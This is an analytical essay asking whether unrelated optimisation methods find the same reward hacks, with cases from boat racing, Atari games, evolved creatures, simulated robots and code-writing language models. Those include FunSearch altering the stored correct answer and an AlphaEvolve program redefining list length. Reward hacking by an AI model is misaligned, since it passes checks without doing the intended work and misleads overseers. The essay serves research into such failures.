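# Convergent reward hacking: why unrelated optimisation algorithms can find the same exploit

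## What is an exploit, and when have two optimisers found the same one?

Reward hacking happens when a procedure that searches for high-scoring behaviour finds a way to score well without doing what the score's designers wanted. Researchers have reported it in evolved circuits, game-playing agents and language models that write code. These systems search in different ways. Some adjust a neural network after each reward, some vary a population of candidates and keep the fittest, and some draw many answers and submit the best. Reports occasionally describe what looks like the same exploit in systems that search differently. When methods with nothing in common find the same flaw, it probably lies in the task rather than in any one method. This inference depends on what "flaw", "same" and "nothing in common" mean, and all three are hard to define.

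The standard example of an exploit comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, to play it. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other players, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

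The *intended goal* here was to win the race. The *objective*, the number that training pushed upwards, was the game's score. The *environment* was the game, including the lagoon and the reappearing targets. The *optimiser*, meaning any procedure that searches for high-scoring behaviour, was a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Circling the lagoon is an *exploit* because it scores well on the objective without achieving the intended goal.

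In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such stories from machine-learning researchers, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the course layout mattered as well as the scoring rule, because the agent would probably not have learned to circle under the same rule if the targets had been in other places or there had been no lagoon. DeepMind (2020) said the points for targets had changed the optimal policy (a policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation), which would mean that a perfect learner would circle too. OpenAI's evidence is narrower. OpenAI reported that one agent scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course in the normal way, but did not report a second algorithm doing the same, so the best-known exploit in the field is not evidence of convergence.

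The objective can also differ from the score shown on the screen. Many agents for Atari games train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) gives the example of bowling, where ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300. Clipping reduces that reward to 1, so the agent does better by knocking the pins down one at a time. Two optimisers playing the same game may therefore have different objectives, and anyone comparing their exploits needs to check this first.

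### A definition with no optimiser in it

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, one for the objective and one for the intended goal, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

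$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, some policy change raises one reward and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the objective counts only the attic.

| Policy | Objective | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

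A robot that switches from the second row to the first gains a point on the objective and loses a point of what the owner wanted. If the objective counts the attic and the bedroom instead, no such reversal exists. The single room left out is worth one point, and a higher score on the objective always brings in at least one more room to make up for it. The available policies matter just as much. Lock the kitchen, so that the robot can clean only the other two rooms, and even the attic-only objective becomes safe, although nobody has touched either reward function. (All this assumes a robot that does not choose rooms at random; with every randomised policy allowed, nearly all imperfect objectives are hackable.)

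The definition is strict in one way, since any reversal counts, however slight. A robot that cleans one room rather than two counts, though it is a much milder case than the boat on fire. More important here, Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path that optimisation takes through the space of policies. Whether an exploit *exists* depends on the objective, the goal, the environment and the policies available. Whether a given optimiser will find it within its search budget is a separate question, which we call the optimiser's *reach*, and two optimisers can match or differ only in this respect.

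### Flawed scores and buggy environments

Dharna and colleagues sort exploits into two groups. In the first, the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. In the second, the rule may be reasonable, but the environment contains a glitch or omits a constraint. Both kinds have occurred in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of learning agents fights small battles in the game StarCraft II. Its designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields, but one enemy race has shields that grow back. The agents learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover and hit them again. In early experiments without this detailed reward, agents instead ran out of the area in which the learning software controlled them, and the game's fairly competent built-in AI took over and fought the battle.

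The designers stopped the second trick by changing how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the designers had penalised the handover instead, the same behaviour would have been classed under flawed rewards. The distinction therefore depends partly on which repair the designers choose, and the optimiser has no access to that distinction. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an agent that discovers a memory error in the code of its reward function, and observed that for the agent "this is not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

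Not every bug can be exploited, either. The score in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge overflows past one million, and *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that the standard Atari test software treated the overflow as a reward of minus one million. An optimiser that encountered this bug would learn to avoid it, because the overflow lowers its reward.

Flaws of both sorts are common even in environments that experts build for training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 305 fixes were merged across 114 repositories of training environments during a single reinforcement-learning run. Some of the flaws leaked answers. For example, one set of programming tasks exposed the official solution through the project's version history. Others were broken tasks, such as problems with an empty description, so the 305 fixes are not a count of exploits.

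### How the optimisers search

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning runs the current policy, then shifts the policy's parameters to make the actions that came before high reward more likely. The steps are small, so the search mostly stays near behaviour the policy already produces. Value-based reinforcement learning estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It corrects each estimate using the reward that arrives and the estimate for the next situation, so the effect of a late reward spreads back to earlier choices.

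An evolution strategy treats the policy as a long list of numbers. It makes many copies with random changes, runs them all and moves the list towards the copies that scored best. It doesn't track which action earned what reward. Quality-diversity search also varies existing solutions, but it keeps an archive of diverse ones. MAP-Elites, a well-known example, sorts candidates into cells by some measured trait and keeps the best scorer in each cell, so a strange, mediocre solution can survive long enough to become the parent of a good one.

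Tree search branches out from situations it has already reached. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a version that plays many copies of a game in parallel. At intervals, it restarts the failed copies from the state of the surviving copy with the most reward, breaking ties in favour of unfamiliar situations. The paper contrasts this search, which moves directly through the states of the game, with evolutionary methods, which vary the parameters of a policy.

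Best-of-n sampling, the simplest optimiser, draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. The model never changes, so this method can only find exploits that the model already sometimes produces. If an exploit appears with probability p in each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an exploit that appears once in a thousand answers, that is about 10 percent with 100 draws and 63 percent with 1,000.

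In program search, a language model writes and rewrites computer code, an automatic evaluator runs it, and the model builds on the best programs in the next round. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical problems, works this way. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had also located the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that a user of AlphaEvolve, a similar system, described a program that redefined what the length of a list means. Random changes to a list of parameters would not produce this kind of exploit.

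| Optimiser | What it needs from the objective |
|---|---|
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | A reward for each run; intermediate rewards help greatly |
| Value-based reinforcement learning | Rewards tied to particular steps, on a manageable scale |
| Evolution strategy | One total per run; a ranking of the copies is often enough |
| Quality-diversity search | A total per run, plus a measurement of how each candidate behaves |
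| Tree search | Some sign of progress along the way, and a simulator that can return to an earlier state |
| Best-of-n sampling | A ranking of finished answers |
| Program search with a language model | A score for each program that runs |

None of these methods needs the gradient of the objective itself. The gradient in "policy gradient" is that of the policy's own action probabilities, which the algorithm can always differentiate. Almost any of these methods can therefore optimise an objective that returns only a final number, and that number contains no information about what the designers meant by it.

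### Three grades of sameness

The strictest grade is the *same bug*, in which two optimisers exploit the identical flaw in one environment. In the Atari game Road Runner, a player who dies at a precise moment gets to repeat part of the first level, which yields more points than the harder second level. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes deep reinforcement-learning agents as already notorious for discovering this "score exploit". The flaw is clearly the same each time, but the optimisers all belong to one broad family, so this is a weak example of unrelated optimisers finding the same bug.

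The next kind of match is the *same mechanism*, where different steps lead to the same causal trick. For example, language models learn to pad their answers when longer answers score higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this verbosity under reinforcement learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning from the judgements of another AI, and direct tuning on preferred answers. This is a survey's classification and isn't based on a controlled comparison.

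The loosest grade is the *same kind*, meaning a similar trick in different environments. MAP-Elites produced a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved without its feet touching the ground. Years later, a method called PPGA produced a simulated humanoid that dropped to the floor and slid on its hips with almost no foot contact. Dharna and colleagues cite the two cases together as evidence that evolution and reinforcement learning discover similar exploits.

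At this end of the scale, a vague enough description can make any two exploits match. The CoastRunners boat and the StarCraft agents both "collect a reward that renews itself", but one exploit depends on the layout of a harbour and the other on shields. A practical check is to compare the repairs that the exploits would need. One patch to Road Runner would stop every agent that uses the score exploit. Stopping verbosity requires the same correction, removing the reward for length, in each scoring system. The upside-down robot and the sliding humanoid need different repairs in separate simulators.

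### What "unrelated" has to mean

Two optimisers converge on an exploit, in the minimal sense, when both find it and neither copied the other. For their agreement to be evidence about the objective, they should also share no code, training data, starting point or prior knowledge of the exploit. They must share the objective, and to find the same bug they must also share the environment. Anything else they have in common could explain their agreement instead.

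Reruns of the same algorithm fail this test most obviously. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of automated testing for the ice-hockey game NHL26, ran a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm repeatedly and got 9 strategies based on one type of shot and 11 based on another, all from similar positions. When the reward excluded strategies already found, the search found both of these and eight more. The agreement among the original twenty runs therefore reflected one optimiser's tendency to find the same two strategies. Shared code can have the same effect less visibly. For example, if two different algorithms use the same reward-clipping routine, and it gives one bowling pin the same reward as several, both will learn to aim for single pins.

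An optimiser's starting point can affect whether it adopts an exploit, as an example from Minecraft shows. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model to imitate human players and then improved it with reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent found a glitch in the recipe book that made an item appear in its inventory, which earned the reward without any crafting. When the researchers started instead from a model trained further on the first few minutes of human play, the agent did not come to rely on the glitch. They suspect that this model already knew the proper way to craft too well to do so. Starting from the same model could presumably also lead two optimisers to the same exploit.

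Prior knowledge is the hardest condition to verify, and older and newer systems differ on it. In *Go-Explore* (2019), a search that worked from shrunken screen images of Montezuma's Revenge found a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse". The best result in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level relied on it. People had already documented the bug, but the search could not read about it. A language model may well have read about the exploit that it "finds". *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with search methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged, and reports that reinforcement learning rediscovered real regulatory loopholes, since closed, without any instruction to look for loopholes. Closed loopholes are documented, so the model may have read about them. The study's fictional cases are better evidence of independent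 discovery, because the model has less to remember.

A method's name is a poor guide to how much it has in common with another method. PPGA, the reinforcement-learning method in the comparison between the humanoid and the six-legged robot, takes its central idea from novelty search, an evolutionary technique that rewards new behaviour. Like MAP-Elites, it tries to collect many different gaits. Some of the agreement between PPGA and MAP-Elites may come from what they have in common.

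## Have different algorithms found the same exploit in the same game?

Old Atari games are a good place to look for convergence because researchers have tried many algorithms on the same titles, and every copy of a title contains the same bugs. The fullest accounts of exploits concern Montezuma's Revenge and Road Runner. In each game, a single algorithm found the same exploit repeatedly. There is much less evidence that a second, unrelated algorithm also found either exploit, and some of it looks weaker when checked against the work that later papers cite for it.

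### Montezuma's Revenge

The player guides an explorer through levels of 24 rooms each, picking up keys, opening doors and avoiding traps. Each level ends in a treasure room, where the explorer normally collects gems for a while before moving on to the next level. A specific sequence of actions triggers the "treasure room curse", which leaves the explorer there indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing.

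Of the 100 *Go-Explore* runs in the experiment, 57 finished the first level, and 51 of those got their best result by using the curse. All 100 runs used the same algorithm and settings. Each run kept an archive of the situations it had reached, and repeatedly picked one, went back to it and tried random actions from there. If this led to a known situation with a higher score, the new route replaced the old one. A room that gives out gems forever suits this procedure well, since every extra gem counts as an improvement. The 51 runs are good evidence that this search usually finds the curse once it can finish the level, but they provide no evidence about other kinds of search.

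For a second set of 50 runs, the researchers changed the settings. They gave the search the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys in hand. They also made it prefer the most advanced level it had reached, giving situations one level behind a tenth of the weight and situations two levels behind a hundredth. Every run finished at least seven levels, and none of the highest-scoring results used the curse. *Go-Explore* attributes the difference to the preference for advanced levels, which kept the search from lingering in treasure rooms that it could already get past. The game still had the bug and still gave points for the gems, so changing how the same algorithm chose where to look was enough to remove the exploit from its best results.

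It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning would find the curse. *Go-Explore* has a second phase, in which reinforcement learning turns the best recorded routes into a network that can play the game. The researchers first removed every route that used the curse. The trained networks finished the first level in 99.8 percent of tests, which they could not have done if they had used the curse. But the networks learned from routes that all led out of the treasure room, so this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning overlooks the curse.

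Most earlier reinforcement-learning agents couldn't have found the exploit because they never reached the treasure room at the end of the first level. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) gave a value-based agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, which shrank as the screens became familiar. After 50 million frames, the agent had visited 15 rooms of the level, while the same agent without the bonus had visited two. According to *Go-Explore*, standard algorithms without such bonuses failed to finish the level after as many as 22 billion frames, and one of the best methods with a bonus finished it in 10 percent of its runs.

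The bug that Mhammedi and Cohan found with their tree search is in a different room, the one in the middle of each level with a torch and a rolling skull. An explorer hanging from the rope on the right can jump left and hit the platform where the skull rolls. If the explorer has a key at that moment, the game takes the key and gives an unintended reward. The key in the level's first room reappears after a delay, so the explorer can keep fetching it and returning to the platform for another reward indefinitely.

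The loop is especially damaging here because the search restarts failed copies of the game from the leading copy and periodically moves the surviving copies there too. A copy that goes round the loop gains reward without finishing the level, and the search then moves the other copies into the loop. Mhammedi and Cohan therefore wrote a detector for a reward in the middle room combined with the movement of a jump from the rope, and had the search treat any copy that triggered it as dead. They don't report how many runs had found the bug before they blocked it.

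Another behaviour involving the same key is not a bug. After the search, Mhammedi and Cohan used reinforcement learning to train networks on the routes it had found. Some of the highest-scoring networks walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key returns, instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. This sometimes lets them finish a level faster. Mhammedi and Cohan call the returning key a feature of the game, since some levels require the player to use it several times. Waiting for it also doesn't fit the definition of an exploit used here, because players are supposed to finish levels.

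| Behaviour | What keeps paying | Does it need the returning key? | Which optimiser found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure room curse | Gems that keep appearing | No | The search in *Go-Explore* |
| Middle-room loop | A bug that exchanges a key for a reward | Yes, to continue without end | The tree search of Mhammedi and Cohan |
| Waiting in the first room | Keys that help to finish levels sooner | Yes | Reinforcement learning, starting from routes found by that tree search |

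The curse and the middle-room loop are the same kind of exploit, since each collects a renewable reward without finishing the level. But they are separate bugs, because a programmer could let the explorer leave the treasure room without changing the skull's platform, or repair the platform without stopping the gems. Removing the returning key would end the loop, but it would also spoil the levels that need the key more than once, and the platform would still give a reward for any key the explorer carried. The loop and waiting in the first room both depend on the returning key, which works as intended.

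Mhammedi and Cohan credit Tim Salimans and Richard Chen with documenting the returning key earlier, in 2018. The two reports are not fully independent evidence, because Mhammedi and Cohan trained their networks with Salimans and Chen's method, which starts the agent near the end of a recorded game and moves the starting point back as the agent improves. If networks from both groups learned to wait for the key, the shared method could be part of the reason.

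The treasure room presents a similar difficulty. When Mhammedi and Cohan tested their networks, they discarded any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, to keep the curse from inflating the scores. They describe the rule as a guard against a well-known exploit and do not say that any of their networks triggered the exploit, so their precaution doesn't count as a second discovery.

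The two searches are also too similar for a good comparison of unrelated algorithms. Mhammedi and Cohan write that, outside problems small enough to list every situation in a table, Go-Explore is the only other method they know of that explores without training a policy to do so. Both methods return to earlier game states, and both explore with random actions that they tend to repeat for several steps. The conditions also differed slightly, because the Go-Explore search ran on a version of the game with no randomness, while the tree search ran on one that repeated the previous action 25 percent of the time. In Montezuma's Revenge, then, two related optimisers found two different bugs, and runs agreed at a high rate on one of them.

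### Road Runner

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player's bird along a road. The bird earns points by eating seed and by knocking out the coyote.

The score exploit, in which an agent dies on purpose to replay part of the first level, works because of how the agent learns. Let $V_1$ be the points the agent can expect from repeating the first level, and $V_2$ the points it can expect on the second level with its current skills. Dying is expected to score more than moving on as long as $V_1 > V_2$. $V_2$ starts low because the second level takes a long time to master, and it stays low because an agent that keeps dying on the first level gets no practice on the second. *Trial without Error* calls this a local optimum, a strategy that every small change makes worse, and says that a human player would never get stuck there.

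*Trial without Error* claims that the exploit was already well known in deep reinforcement-learning agents, and cites Bellemare and colleagues. The only support in their paper is one entry in an appendix that sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore. The appendix lists eight games, including Road Runner, under "Score Exploit". In these games, an agent that usually takes the action it rates highest, and occasionally a random one, ends up maximising the score without achieving the game's stated objective. The appendix doesn't describe what the agent does in Road Runner or mention deliberate deaths.

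Bellemare and colleagues also published Road Runner scores for three algorithms, but the scores don't show which of them learned the exploit, because an agent can score highly without it. The algorithms were DQN, a value-based method; A3C, which combines a policy gradient with value estimates; and A3C with the bonus for unfamiliar screens. In one set of tests, the researchers treated each life as a separate episode. An agent trained this way has no reason to die for a replay, because the points it would earn afterwards belong to another episode. A3C still averaged 41,059 points, or 50,646 with the bonus, and DQN averaged 24,933.

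A3C is therefore the only algorithm with a described case in the two papers, and the only one that *Trial without Error* ran on this game. Even the two versions of A3C had different objectives. Bellemare and colleagues clipped rewards, while the agent in *Trial without Error* trained on the game's points divided by 100, which preserves their relative size. Repeating the first level may earn more reward under both objectives, but a report of the exploit under one doesn't show that it does so under the other.

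In *Trial without Error*, researchers tried to stop the Road Runner agent from dying on the first level. A person watched it play for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cost it a life there. A neural network trained on these decisions then took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty whenever it chose an action that the person or the network blocked.

At first the agent rarely died. After 16 million frames its death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no protection. Videos showed that the network was still blocking the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the coyote. The researchers presume that the network failed because the bird looks different there from how it looks in the training data. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes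 in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without protection.

By the grades of sameness set out earlier, this is the same bug, since both versions gain from the same replay and differ only in the route to the coyote. The optimiser was A3C both times, so the episode isn't an example of convergence between algorithms. But it does suggest that the incentive comes from the game rather than from one lucky sequence of moves. Blocking the usual way of dying didn't remove the benefit of the replay, and the agent found another way to get it. In preliminary experiments, A3C had got past an even earlier version of the blocking network by other means.

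In Pong, the researchers took a blocking network trained on one A3C agent and tried it on others, including A3C agents with different designs and an agent trained with Double DQN, a value-based method. The network stopped all of them from entering a forbidden part of the screen. The researchers did not repeat the test in Road Runner, where it would have shown whether a value-based agent also learns to die, and whether it goes to the same corner to die.

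### Other games in which dying pays

Whether an agent can gain from dying depends partly on where researchers end an episode. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained game-playing networks with a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. They let each episode continue through all the player's lives so that the search could learn strategies that spanned several lives. In Q*bert, where the method also found a scoring bug, one network learned to bait an enemy into following it off the edge of the platform. The network lost a life with each jump, but it got enough points for killing the enemy to earn a new one, and it kept repeating the cycle.

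Agents trained with reinforcement learning and with an evolution strategy have thus both learned to die deliberately for points, but their exploits are only similar in kind. The Road Runner exploit depends on replaying a level. The Q*bert exploit is a cycle that depends on how many points are needed to earn an extra life. If that number had been higher, the cycle would have stopped being worthwhile, but the Road Runner exploit would still have worked.

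In Pitfall, two optimisers can face different games depending on whether play continues after a death. An explorer who enters a room from the right and dies soon afterwards reappears on the left, past any hazards in the middle. *Go-Explore* describes this as a form of teleportation and, partly for this reason, let episodes continue after a death in Pitfall. The tree search of Mhammedi and Cohan treats the loss of a life as a failure and abandons that copy of the game, so it cannot use the shortcut. If only one of the two searches used it, the difference would be weak evidence of how well either of them explores.

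### Breakout and convergence without an exploit

Different algorithms can also find the same strategy without exploiting a flaw in the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The best solution Chrabaszcz and colleagues found with their evolution strategy opens a hole on one side of the wall and sends the ball through it, which earns many points from a single bounce. They observe that this looks similar to the best strategies found by reinforcement learning. The strategy is clever but not an exploit, because the player is supposed to break bricks.

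This is a more convincing match between different families of algorithm than Montezuma's Revenge or Road Runner provides. The evolution strategy compared 798 altered networks at each step by their total scores alone, whereas DQN learns from the rewards that follow each action. But the two methods were not completely separate, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues used almost the same network design as the original DQN work and the same standard processing of the screen into small grey images.

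The evidence is also limited. It consists of researchers watching recordings of play, and although evolution can find the tunnel, it seldom held on to it in these experiments. From slightly different starting conditions, the network that produced the best solution often lost quickly with only a few points. At the paper's standard settings, three training runs ended with averages of 105.7, 80 and 12.7 points over 30 test games, and in each case the spread was larger than the average. A second evolution strategy, developed by OpenAI and more similar to a policy gradient, did no better than 26.1.

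Different algorithms may have found the tunnel partly because it brings in many separate rewards in a short time, so it scores well whether or not researchers clip each reward to 1. Other strategies depend on the size of a single reward. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they think this is why their networks concentrated on large ones, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim. In Space Invaders, the best network hit the mother ship every time it crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, the network picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and collected the reward for each new arrival.

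*Trial without Error* trained its Double DQN agent on Space Invaders with clipped rewards, so the agent got no more reward for hitting the mother ship than for hitting any other target. The clipping alone could explain any difference in how the two agents treat the mother ship.

Separate runs of the same algorithm can also converge on poor play. In Seaquest, most of the evolution-strategy runs learned to dive to the bottom of the sea and shoot left and right, hitting an occasional enemy until the oxygen ran out. In Enduro, a racing game, they learned to stay in the middle of the road and accelerate, bouncing off the cars in front. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that these strategies are hard to leave because they are easy to reach and score far more than random play. Neither strategy needs a flaw in the game. Bellemare and colleagues include Seaquest in their list of eight games with a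 score exploit, but they don't describe the exploit, so we can't tell from the list whether their agent used the same strategy.

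## Do the same exploits recur in simulated bodies?

The Atari evidence is mostly one algorithm finding one bug many times. Research on simulated robots and creatures is more varied. Evolution and reinforcement learning have both produced bodies that fall over instead of walking or travel without using their feet. But the matching cases come from different simulators, and the optimisers are more alike than one would expect from their names.

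### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks. A small neural network in each creature set the forces at its joints, and evolution changed the body and the network together. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that in his early attempts to evolve walking, Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Some turned a somersault as they fell, which kept them moving forward for longer.

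A simple model shows why height raised the score. Take a thin pole of height $h$ that tips over while its foot stays in place. Its centre starts at $h/2$ above the foot and ends at $h/2$ to one side, so over $T$ seconds the centre's average speed along the ground is

$$\frac{h}{2T}.$$

In a ten-second trial, a 2-metre pole that falls over averages 0.1 metres per second and a 20-metre pole averages 1 metre per second, without any effort at the joints. The taller pole also lands faster, because it has more potential energy to turn into rotation. The tip of a pole of height $h$ hits the ground at $\sqrt{3gh}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 24 metres per second for the 20-metre pole, and a somersault can turn some of this speed into extra distance. A creature that falls can therefore improve its score just by being taller, whereas walking needs a body and a controller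 that work together.

This exploit doesn't need an error in the simulator, since a real pole would fall too. The flaw was in the score, which counted movement powered by the creature's starting height. Sims fixed it by giving each creature time to settle before its movement began to count.

Rewarding height also led to exploits when Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump in a different simulator. He first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a motionless tower. He then scored creatures by how far above the ground they raised the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures now did nearly ten times better. Each was a long pole with a heavy "head". It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the block at its foot high into the air.

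The best-known reinforcement-learning counterpart is *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (Ha, 2018), which used a single search to adjust both the dimensions of a two-legged walker's leg parts and the weights of its neural network. The walker had to cross uneven ground within a time limit without falling, in a two-dimensional physics simulator called Box2D. When Ha left the dimensions unconstrained, the search usually began by lengthening the rear legs, which let the walker tumble further along the course. With a scaling rule that made large sizes easier to reach, the search produced an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit.

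Ha's fix was to keep every dimension within 75 percent of its original value. In the run he describes in detail, the walker then hopped along on its legs as if they were springs and scored 359, compared with 347 for the original body. On a harder course with pits and obstacles, two of the four leg parts ended at 59.3 and 58.9 units, just under the limit of 59.5. Long legs are useful for crossing pits, so this is not an exploit, but it suggests that the limit was restraining the search.

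Sims and Ha provide weaker evidence of convergence than the labels "evolution" and "reinforcement learning" suggest, because both searches that produced tall, falling bodies judged each candidate by its total score. Ha's method comes from REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, but he used a version that draws 192 complete sets of parameters at random, runs each one 16 times, and shifts the next draw towards the sets that scored best. Ha notes that OpenAI's evolution strategy is closely based on the same section of the original REINFORCE paper. He expected methods that compare whole runs to have an advantage because the body is set once at the start of a run, which makes the reward sparser.

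Reinforcement learning can also learn to exploit falling when it can't change the body. *The Walking Robot Problem*, a MathWorks video tutorial, describes a robot rewarded for forward velocity that dives forward for a quick burst of speed and then falls over. The tutorial suggests penalising falls or giving more reward the longer the robot stays up. This is a teaching example, not an experiment, so it adds little evidence.

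All of these bodies gain from falling, but the fix for one is hard to apply to another. Ha's limit needs an original design to measure against, and Sims's creatures had none. Sims's settling period wouldn't stop the MathWorks robot, which could stand still until scoring began and then dive. These exploits are the same kind by the grades of sameness used here, because they share one physical principle but each exploits a separate flaw in its task.

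### Moving without feet

The six-legged robot that walked on its back came from a project by Antoine Cully and his co-workers, who wanted a robot that could lose a leg or a motor and find another way to walk within two minutes. They used MAP-Elites to prepare a large archive of gaits in simulation. The objective was speed, and the archive sorted gaits by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground.

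The team assumed that the cell for zero foot contact would stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second to measure the steady gait rather than the starting position. Any contact the feet made before the flip didn't count. Sims had closed a loophole by ignoring the start of each trial, but here the same precaution helped the robot score zero.

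PPGA, the method that produced the sliding humanoid, also searches for the fastest gait at every level of foot contact. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, define the contact measure for foot $i$ as

$$m_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \delta_i(s_t),$$

where $T$ is the length of the trial and $\delta_i(s_t)$ is 1 if the foot is touching the ground at step $t$ and 0 if it isn't. One fast jumping gait in their archive has values of 30 percent for the left foot and 22 percent for the right.

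The usual humanoid task ends a trial when the torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, because a robot that walks well for ten seconds doesn't then lose credit for thrashing on the floor. Batra and his co-workers told Dharna and colleagues that they removed the limit to see what PPGA would find. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground.

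Both results depend on the contact measure leaving out elbows and hips, so a robot lying on the floor can get the same zero as one in mid-air. The researchers assumed that a robot has to stand on its feet if it isn't jumping, but neither simulator enforced this.

The measure also steered both searches towards footless movement, because even a slow gait with zero contact could enter the archive. PPGA goes further by favouring gaits that fill empty cells. It uses PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to find which changes to the network would increase speed and which would increase each foot's contact. An evolution strategy then tries different mixtures of these changes, and a mixture with a negative weight on a foot's contact pushes the humanoid to use that foot less. PPGA therefore contains an evolutionary method, and its archive descends from the one in MAP-Elites. Training PPO alone, with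 no height limit and no archive, would be a better test of whether reinforcement learning tends to find this gait.

It's also debatable whether either gait is an exploit. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk among unexpected but valid solutions, and describe no fix for it. A robot that may lose the use of its feet could well need such a gait. Dharna and colleagues call the elbow walk an exploit and compare it with the sliding humanoid, although Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers. The answer depends on the intended goal, because both robots failed if the goal was to walk upright but succeeded if it was to find a fast gait for every pattern of foot contact.

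### Errors in the simulated physics

Some simulated bodies have benefited from genuine bugs, often in the code that handles contact between objects. The evolutionary cases below come from Lehman and colleagues, and the reinforcement-learning cases from a hide-and-seek game that Dharna and colleagues describe.

| Optimiser | System | Behaviour | Weakness in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Sims's jumping creatures | Knocked two corners of their own bodies together and shot into the air | Faulty response to collisions |
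| Evolution | Soft-bodied robots | Shrank to a few cells and vibrated across the floor | Small bodies got long time steps, so they sank into the floor and the simulator pushed them out |
| Evolution | Robots in the video game NERO | Wiggled up vertical walls | A little-known bug in the game engine |
| Reinforcement learning | Hiding team in hide-and-seek | Pushed ramps through the outer wall, out of the other team's reach | Faulty contact at certain angles |
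| Reinforcement learning | Seeking team in hide-and-seek | Rode on top of boxes to get into shelters | Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground |

The soft-bodied robots and the hiding team come closest to matching across the two families, because both relied on one solid object passing into another. The robots got free energy each time the simulator corrected the overlap, while the hiders used the overlap to get a ramp out of the arena. The fixes for the soft robots were more damping at the floor, a larger minimum body and a new way of calculating the time step. None of these would have kept the ramps inside the hide-and-seek arena, which ran on a different physics engine.

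### One body, several algorithms

Many researchers use the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, as a test, so it seems well suited to comparing optimisers on a single body. Researchers report anecdotally that half-cheetahs flip over or cartwheel forwards instead of running. These anecdotes would be evidence of convergence only if we knew the algorithm, the reward and the number of runs that ended in a flip in each case. Without those details, they could all involve one family of algorithms, or different versions of the reward.

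Different optimisers haven't always produced the same behaviour in the same kind of body. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that OpenAI's evolution strategy found gaits that never appeared with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can change at each step. An unusual gait isn't necessarily an exploit, since the robot is still walking. But the result suggests that the two methods explore different behaviour, and that one could find an exploit the other misses.

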